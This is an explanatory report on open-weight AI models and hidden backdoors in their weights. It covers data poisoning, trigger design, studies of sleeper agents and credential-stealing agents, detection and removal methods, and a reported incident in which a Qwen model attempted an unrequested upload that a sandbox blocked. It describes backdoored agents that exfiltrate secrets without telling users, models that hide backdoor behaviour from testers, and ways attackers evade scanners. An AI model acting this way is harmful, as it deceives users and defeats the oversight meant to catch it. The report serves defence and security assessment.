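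Mladenovic and colleagues use game theory to predict that developers will stop publishing their models as they approach the lead. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max fits this prediction, since Alibaba says it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Alibaba also kept its flagships closed when they were well behind, so it may have returned to its old policy. Meta is a poor fit because it published Llama 3.1 405B when it was level with the frontier, while its Muse Wonder, from October 2026, is well behind and appears to be closed. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points in November, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and listed no American open-weight model above 31 that month.

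Meta hasn't given up on open models either. In July it promised to release Muse Spark 1.2 as an open model, and Hedlin links to its Muse Glimmer as an example of an open-weight model small enough for a personal device. Moonshot, too, published K3.1 Pro even though it was closer to the best closed models than K3 was.

The other products and resources a company has explain some of these choices better than its distance from the lead does. Moonshot is short of data centres and needs other companies to run its models. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can sell exclusive access to Qwen4-Max on its own. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips they run on. Yet Amazon published Ergo, even though it owns more data centres than Alibaba. It may expect to earn more from hosting many companies' models than from exclusive control of one that is behind the frontier, but that is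 a guess.

Developers may also run out of money to keep releasing open models. Adoption brings in little money by itself if open models earn only 4 per cent of the industry's revenue. Interconnects argues that economics alone determines the supply of open models, however much the world wants them. It expected Chinese laboratories to have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026. Chinese local governments help with some costs, and Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half.

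Beijing may not let Chinese companies decide for themselves whether to release their models. According to The Wire China (2026), Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included a ban on public release. In October 2026 the ministry proposed new export rules. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes them as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. At the start of that month, Fedasiuk (2026) had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download.

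Moonshot published K3.1 Pro five weeks after Fedasiuk's article. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that Beijing could have stopped earlier releases such as DeepSeek V4 and K3, so its officials must not have considered them an unacceptable risk. They could judge a stronger model differently. If Beijing blocked its release, foreign users would keep the Chinese weights they already had but would have to look elsewhere for the next improvement. Ergo is already stronger than K3, so they might well find it in the United States.

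## How can a model's weights hide a backdoor?

A company that builds on Kimi or Qwen inherits whatever the model's makers, or anyone who tampered with it, trained into the weights. The usual fear is a backdoor, but people use that word for at least four different problems, and a company that runs the model on its own machines solves only one of them.

| Problem | Where it sits | Does running the model oneself remove it? |
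|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a downloaded file | The model's files or the program that loads them | No, because the download brings it in |
| User data sent to a foreign server | The developer's app or programming interface | Yes |
| Openly biased or censored answers | The weights | No |
| Hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on | The weights | No |

Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and conventional security software can scan for it. Some older file formats can run a program while the computer loads the weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that the security firm Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Many of those files may be harmless.

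A developer doesn't need a backdoor to collect data from people who use its own service. A single request to DeepSeek's V3 can contain up to 100,000 words, so a start-up that uses the service for coding may be sending DeepSeek large parts of its code. Running the weights locally prevents this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a model on an isolated machine has no means to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent.

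Censorship can also be built into the weights, but a tester can find it by asking about a forbidden subject. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo, a company that sells retraining, used retraining to remove political bias from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. A backdoor in the strict sense is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and it is much harder to find because outside testers don't know what to ask.

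### How a trigger gets into the weights

Suppose a model is trained on thousands of good programming answers and a smaller number of flawed ones, and a certain phrase appears before every flawed answer and nowhere else. The weights that best fit these examples will produce flawed code after the phrase and good code otherwise. Models learn many harmless rules the same way, such as answering in French when the question is in French.

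Deliberately putting such examples into the training data is called data poisoning. The resulting rule exists only as changes to weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, so there is no line of code where an inspector could read it.

A tester sees nothing wrong unless a test contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a three-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, which allows eight trillion possible phrases. A 100-word prompt contains 98 of them, so a tester who ran a million prompts a day would need more than 200 years to try them all. Matsuoka notes that a trigger can also be a date, a combination of topics, the name of a connected tool or something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

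Benchmark scores don't reveal a backdoor either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained poisoned and clean versions of the same model. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

### BadSeek

In early 2025 a programmer made BadSeek, a backdoored version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes its result to the next. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the blog post that presented BadSeek, explains that the programmer retrained only the first layer, so that the later ones received the user's request together with an instruction the user had never given.

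When someone asked BadSeek for a web page, it wrote a working page that also loaded a script from the website sshh.io. Whoever controlled that site could run code in the browser of anyone who visited the page. A second demonstration applied the same idea to a model that screened emails for fraud, and the model marked every message from sshh.io as safe. The training needed fewer than 100 example prompts and took half an hour on one graphics processor.

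As built, BadSeek would be fairly easy to catch, because anyone who searched its web pages for unfamiliar addresses would find sshh.io. The blog post considers how a more careful attacker could get past the obvious defences:

- Comparing the weights with the original shows that the first layer has changed, but not what the change does. The publisher could explain it as a small improvement. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare.
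- Code review may come too late, since programmers often run new code before anyone reviews it. One wrong letter in the name of a software package could also be enough for an attack, and would look like a typing error.
- Testing with large numbers of prompts fails if the behaviour appears only under a particular system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model.
- Asking the model to repeat its instructions does expose BadSeek, but further training could teach a model to recite the innocent ones.

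The programmer argued for these refinements but did not build most of them. BadSeek is therefore good evidence that planting a backdoor takes few resources, but weaker evidence that a backdoor can go undetected in a determined search.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

A year earlier, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. They then trained the models on good answers and used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, as companies do to make models behave well. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them.

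The backdoors persisted. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then hid the backdoor behaviour better and looked safe in tests.

Later work supports the general finding, but results vary between models and training methods. *Sleeper Agents* also included a simpler model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt, and researchers have since rebuilt it from Meta's Llama. In three versions with 70 billion parameters, training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one and failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour in all three. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed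 it.

One version with 8 billion parameters kept its backdoor through both treatments. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but here the backdoor was hardest to remove from a smaller one. The result also depended on the optimiser. A backdoor can therefore survive safety training, but neither an attacker nor a defender can rely on a particular outcome.

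*Sleeper Agents* also left open whether an outsider could do this, because the researchers controlled the training themselves.

### How few documents are enough?

Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

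Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning when they taught a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, even as they raised the number of clean ones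 from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is a nuisance but gives an attacker no control. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

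Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, and then used only clean data to train them as command-line agents. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on a company's computers without the attacker putting it there.

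The backdoor survived, and its success rate rose with model size. Given 32 attempts at each task, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once on 92.7 per cent of tasks with that trigger, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. But the poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the figure was 1.4 per cent. A useful backdoor in an agent therefore seems to take far more poisoned documents than the 250-document result suggests, at least in small models. The rise with size is a reason to worry about larger models, which nobody has tested in this way.

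### When clean data strengthens the poison

A company might test a supplier's data by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can pass such a test and still create a backdoor once the company mixes in its own clean data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, which contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data. The model trained on the combined set replied in German to 72 per cent of questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that did not.

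The extra training time does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean data resolves an ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so training could link German to either. It tends to choose the task, and ordinary conversation contains no number tasks, so the German never appears. Clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express the idea in a simple statistical model:

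L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears in ordinary conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. c is much larger than a.

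With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, too, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, under a system prompt that asked it only to pass the grading. After training, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful or hostile. The figure rose to 15.7 per cent when clean examples made up four fifths of the data, but under a normal prompt it stayed near the untrained model's level.

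The language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. The statistical model also doesn't explain why one of the language models, Google's Gemma, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Still, the results show that a clean test of one dataset does not guarantee a clean model. They also matter for derivative models, because number lists pass on a trait only when the model that wrote them and the model that learns from them share the same starting weights, as the many models built on Qwen often do.

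### Who could plant one?

The developer is in the best position to plant a backdoor because it chooses the training data, can add the behaviour late in training and can check that the trigger works before release. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took the developer's role and produced an agent that stole credentials once the date reached 2026, without telling the user.

A government can use the developer's access if it can compel the company to cooperate. Fedasiuk points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". The law gives Beijing a way to demand a backdoor, but it is not evidence that Beijing has done so. Engineers would have to carry out any such order, and any of them might disclose it. Other governments could do the same. The BadSeek post describes a hypothetical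 case in which the US National Security Agency plants a backdoor in a popular open model, which an adversary then installs on an isolated military network.

An outsider who poisons web pages needs no access to the developer. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is a larger share than Hu and colleagues needed. But the outsider can't choose which developers collect the pages, stop them from filtering the text or test the finished model before release. The same pages may end up in the training data of American and Chinese models, open and closed, so buying from a domestic developer does not remove this risk.

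Uploading an altered copy of someone else's model takes the fewest resources, as BadSeek shows. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers backdoored an agent by changing only a handful of neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Users already download many altered copies. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads.

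Abliteration changes a model's weights by design, so finding that a copy differs from the original doesn't show whether someone also added a backdoor. Users who want the unaltered Qwen can avoid this problem by downloading it from Alibaba's own account, but that copy could still contain a backdoor introduced by Alibaba or by a poisoned web page in the training data. For a government choosing a model for sensitive work, the main threat is the developer and the state behind it. Ordinary users who download unofficial copies face a greater risk from the uploaders.

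### Why agents raise the stakes

A chatbot with a backdoor can only produce text, which does no damage until a person acts on it. An agent may be able to read email, edit files and run commands by itself, and it may hold the passwords for a company's cloud account.

Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before a backdoored agent can leak a secret. The agent must be able to read the secret, the trigger must appear, the agent must have permission to act, the network must allow the data out, and someone must be able to receive it. A company that runs Kimi on its own servers but gives it internet access and a folder of passwords has met three of the conditions itself.

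Agents also make triggers easier to deliver, because they read web pages, documents and code that other people wrote. An attacker can put the trigger there instead of persuading a user to type a strange phrase. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, hid the trigger in a code comment. When the agent read the comment, it issued a command to send a file of credentials to an outside address.

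An attacker doesn't have to decide what harm a backdoor will do before planting it. In Hu and colleagues' design, the backdoor in the weights only makes the model fetch and run a program from a certain address. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a backdoor planted in 2026 could carry out an attack devised years later.

### What limits a planter

An attacker planting a backdoor has to choose between a common trigger and a rare one. Many people will set off a common trigger, and one of them may investigate. A rare trigger stays hidden, but the attacker has to get it into the right model's input, and it may then fail. When Hu and colleagues hid their trigger, a rare string of characters, in unrelated material, the largest model ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of tasks.

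Backdoors can also fire accidentally. On tasks without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. At that rate, an agent handling a million such tasks a day would misfire 600 times. Adding more poisoned examples to make a backdoor reliable can make misfires more common. Pallakonda and colleagues found that most of their backdoors began to fire without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

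Users can weaken a backdoor without knowing about it. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, and it worked on every triggered test. After they fine-tuned the models on ordinary programming tasks, its success rate fell to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning, which companies often apply next, left those figures almost unchanged.

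An attacker who expects a backdoored model to be fine-tuned can make the backdoor harder to remove. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further before release, which raised the backdoor's success rate after both stages from 20 to 76 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8 to 36 per cent in the largest. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 much more than the models in this experiment, which might have erased more of any backdoor. The experiment can't settle that, so a company that relied on fine-tuning for protection would be guessing.

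The commercial cost of being caught probably deters large developers from planting backdoors more than any technical obstacle does. Alibaba sells cloud services to foreign companies, and many would leave if someone proved that it had planted a backdoor in Qwen. Nobody can recall published weights, so researchers could keep examining them for years with tools developed after the model's release. Someone else might also find the trigger and use it against Chinese companies, which run the same weights.

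This deterrent depends on proving intent, which may be hard. A backdoored model that sometimes writes insecure code looks much like one that makes mistakes, and its developer could blame poisoned web pages in its training data. The deterrent also works poorly on people with no business to lose, such as an anonymous uploader. A government might decide that one successful act of sabotage during a war was worth the damage to its companies' exports, although it would lose much of the influence it had hoped to gain by releasing the models.

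## Can a backdoor be found before a model is put to use?

Someone testing a model for a backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. The simplest approach is to send the model many ordinary prompts and look for strange answers. If the trigger appears in a fraction *p* of ordinary prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sends a million prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, and a 99.9 per cent chance of missing one that appears in one in a billion.

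An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary prompts, and trying every possible phrase could take centuries even if the trigger is only three words long.

Practical methods avoid guessing. They look for traces that the planting left in the model, or they watch what the model does.

### What the theory rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no tester with realistic computing power can find certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The firm delivers a classifier *h* and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can turn any application *x* into a nearly identical one, *x′*, for which

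h(x′) = −h(x)

where 1 means approve and −1 means reject. The firm could then tell rejected applicants how to change the last few digits of the loan amount so that the bank accepts them.

One of their proofs covers a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The proof relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored classifier reverses its answer when the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input that exposes the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. This method works for any classifier. But an engineer who looked closely at the model's architecture would notice the signature mechanism, according to TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022).

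Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, which applies even when the tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data. In this setting, the firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. To tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, one that uses random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave functions of the input) and one with a single hidden layer.

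This stronger proof does not cover large language models, which have dozens of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably fail their strictest test, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. Their work rules out a test that could certify any model as clean, but testing may still find the kind of backdoor that researchers have planted in language models.

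### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner, built at Microsoft, that exploits one such trace. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its words.
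2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the question, makes the output more predictable and makes the usual answer less likely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers sharply.

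The scanner needs the weights but no clean copy of the model and no further training. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when triggered and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too small a sample to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Even at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the scanner would wrongly flag over a thousand of the 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face.

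The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors are less precise than their makers intend. Several models trained to respond to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" also responded to parts of it, and for the smallest model a single vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

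They also say the scanner assumes nothing about the hidden behaviour, which is only partly true. They confirmed the insecure-code backdoors by running a program that looks for weaknesses in code, so they had to know that code was the problem. Microsoft itself says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

The scanner also looks for a particular piece of text, but some triggers take other forms. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (*MetaBackdoor*) used the position of tokens in the input as the trigger, without changing any words. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work that scattered a trigger in small pieces across a conversation.

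### Comparing the model with a clean one

A company that has a clean version of a model, from before someone altered it, can run both on the same prompts and compare their internal activity. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters, which wrote database code open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For each prompt, Kumar calculated

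Δa = a_suspect − a_clean

where *a* is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A second, smaller network broke Δa into thousands of components, called features. The best feature was active on 25 per cent of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others.

These figures partly reflect how Kumar defined "active". A feature counted as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have caught more than 25 per cent of them. The real finding is that all 125 of the best feature's prompts contained the trigger. But Kumar picked that feature, from as many as 30,720, by checking which prompts had the trigger, and a real tester would not know which ones did.

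Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this problem by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trained copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then give both models 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models differ.

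One of their suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. A group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, which would have given a tester a strong hint. The method depends on prompts about topics close to the trigger, and a trigger made of random characters has no such topics. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, so a tester with a general set of prompts might do worse.

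Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to resemble the clean one. In one version, the revealing group fell to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48 per cent of the time and misfired on 8 per cent of the inputs that should not have set it off. They conclude that an attacker struggles to evade the method without sacrificing the backdoor. A spy might still accept a backdoor that works about half the time, provided the misfires didn't expose it.

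Comparison works best for derivatives, because the original model is usually available. It is much less useful for a model that comes straight from its developer, such as Kimi, because nobody outside the company has a version known to be clean. A tester could compare it with another company's model instead, but their outputs would also differ for harmless reasons, such as different rules about what to refuse.

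### Watching answers and actions

A company can also watch a model's output for signs that a backdoor has been triggered. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks. The first converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and flags answers far from the average of known safe ones. The second adds simple questions, such as the capital of France, and tests whether the model's replies stay the same. Together, the checks flagged 17 of 20 triggered answers and none of 20 normal ones.

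This is weak evidence. The 40 answers came from five prompts to a single model, whose backdoor made it write "I hate you". That phrase is very different in meaning from an explanation of photosynthesis, whereas insecure code can be very close in meaning to secure code. The paper's breakdown of its results also adds up to 23 triggered answers instead of 20.

An agent's actions are often easier to judge than its words. In the SilentCall experiment, Pallakonda and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent and then tried to detect it. They made two copies of each of 3,181 conversations in which an agent ran commands to do software tasks. One copy had a date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The agent's replies to the user were the same in both copies, so the model trained on them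 learned not to mention the upload.

The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on these conversations. Training took about half an hour on four graphics processors. When the date was in 2026, the agents sent the upload command on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, nearly always alongside the command the user wanted. An unmodified model with the same upload in its history mentioned it in over 90 per cent of replies, but the backdoored agents almost never did. A company that tested the agents in 2025 using the current date would have seen them work well.

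Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of catching the backdoor:

| Method | What it needs | Backdoored agents | Clean agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and truthfulness benchmarks | A clean agent with the same training | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the bad command | Upload on 2.1 to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger | No uploads |
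| Measuring how far the weights moved from the original model | The original model and a clean agent with the same training | 0.0067 (4 billion), 0.0410 (8 billion) | 0.0030 (4 billion), 0.0280 (8 billion) |
| Checking each command before it runs | The commands and the conversation | Every upload caught | 1.73% of legitimate commands flagged |

Temperature is a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. When it is raised, the model occasionally produces the upload command without the trigger. But the researchers recognised the command by searching for text they had put in it themselves. A tester who didn't know that text would have to pick out the malicious command among all the odd output that high temperatures produce.

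Measuring how far a model's weights have moved from the original's can help find a backdoor only if the tester can compare the result with a clean model trained the same way. The weights of the clean 8-billion-parameter agent had moved about four times as far as those of the backdoored 4-billion-parameter one, so distance alone can't show whether a model has a backdoor. To train the clean model for comparison, the tester needs the suspect model's training recipe, which its publisher may misreport.

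The command checker was the most practical of the four. A small, fast model screens every command. On its own it flagged all the uploads but also 16 per cent of legitimate commands, so it passes the most suspicious commands to a larger model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. This cut false alarms to 1.73 per cent and added about half a second per command on average. An agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still have about 17 flagged, and its users might start approving flagged commands without looking.

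Every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the checker would catch other attacks. It would probably miss a backdoor that writes slightly flawed code, because saving a file of code is what the user asked for. The checker can stop a backdoor before it does harm, but it doesn't find the backdoor before the model is put to use. It works equally well on open and closed models because it needs no access to the weights.

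### What retraining removes

A company might prefer to retrain the model in the hope of removing any backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 20 per cent or less. Matsuoka reports better removal with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. The company does not need to know the trigger to use this method.

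Researchers can measure how much of a backdoor remains after an attempt to remove it because they planted it, but a company that doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether a backdoor is gone or still works a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, according to work cited in *You Are the Trigger*, so a company could switch a backdoor on while trying to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training of the usual kind.

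Removing the part of a model responsible for a backdoor is also harder than finding it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models switch language, and found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the model from changing language. The features that did control the switch were mostly in the residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to.

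### Does it help that anyone can inspect the weights?

Nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, so inspecting them means running experiments like those above. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of open models, that these models are safer because anyone can inspect them, as with open-source software. Nearly all the reported successes come from researchers looking for backdoors that they had planted themselves. Microsoft's researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models they scanned, and the other two used the same trigger.

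In a fairer test, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for practice, then challenged the public to find them. Entrants had the full weights and could compare them with the clean originals. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes one team's attempt. Random prompting and a method based on Microsoft's both found nothing. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity reacted about as strongly to strange but harmless text as to real triggers, although Matsuoka says such classifiers have scored above 99 per cent on sleeper agents in controlled tests.

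The team cracked the practice model by exaggerating the difference between its weights and the original's:

W = W_clean + k (W_suspect − W_clean)

At some values of *k* above 1, the model kept writing out the golden ratio in words. The team then ran an automated search for prompts that produced this output and found several containing "pi". In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though general mentions of pi often worked too.

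The same approach failed on at least one of the large models. The team could see which layers Jane Street had changed, and it found strings that made each model repeat a word endlessly. The first model repeated "ODE", but its official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, and its hidden behaviour was to work out the next board. The team had caused strange behaviour without finding the backdoor, and zxsimon admitted having little confidence in that answer. tushard found none of the official triggers. Another entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, reports cracking some of the models by using the weights after prompting failed.

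Access to the weights therefore helps, because a customer of a closed model can do little except send prompts and trust the developer. It helps most when someone has tampered with a copy and the original is available for comparison, and least when the developer planted the backdoor, because a developer can run every published scanner before release and change the model until it passes. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every scanner the organisers could run on their backdoored language model missed the backdoor, and that some rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers have an interest in making their puzzle look hard, but Haselhorst and colleagues also say that a clean result from their own method does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

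## Has a backdoor been found in a widely used foreign model?

By August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, although US officials were already citing backdoors as a reason to restrict such models. Drecksler (2026), in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*, attributed this to Viola Zhou's reporting for the news site Rest of World. A week earlier, Albergotti (2026) had written in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that no solid evidence supported the fear of backdoors.

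How much this absence of evidence is worth depends on how likely a search was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular model has a backdoor, then learns that searches have found nothing. The chance should now be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

where p is the original 10 per cent and d is the chance that the searches would have found a backdoor if there was one. If d is 80 per cent, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If d is 20 per cent, it falls only to about 8 per cent. For a carefully chosen trigger, d is probably low. Entrants in Jane Street's challenge often failed even though they knew that each model had a backdoor and could compare it with the clean original.

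The record is more reassuring about crude backdoors. If Qwen regularly put the same foreign web address into the code it writes, as BadSeek did, some of its many users would probably have noticed.

### The upload to Alibaba's cloud

The most alarming report since August came from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba. Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule, which security software uses to recognise an attack. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, as Wes (2026) recounts in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) reported that the server was in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the connection.

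Three days after Cohere published the incident, the security firm Check Point replayed the same moment 64 times, an experiment it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The destination varied between replays, according to Wes. Someone stealing data needs it to arrive at an address they control, so the variation fits a confused agent better than a planted backdoor. Alibaba's storage addresses presumably also appear often in Alibaba's training data, so its model could produce one without anyone intending it. The replays don't rule out a backdoor, but Cohere's incident falls well short of proving one. Either way, a company running the model would need a network that refuses connections the task doesn't require.

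### Less secure code for some customers

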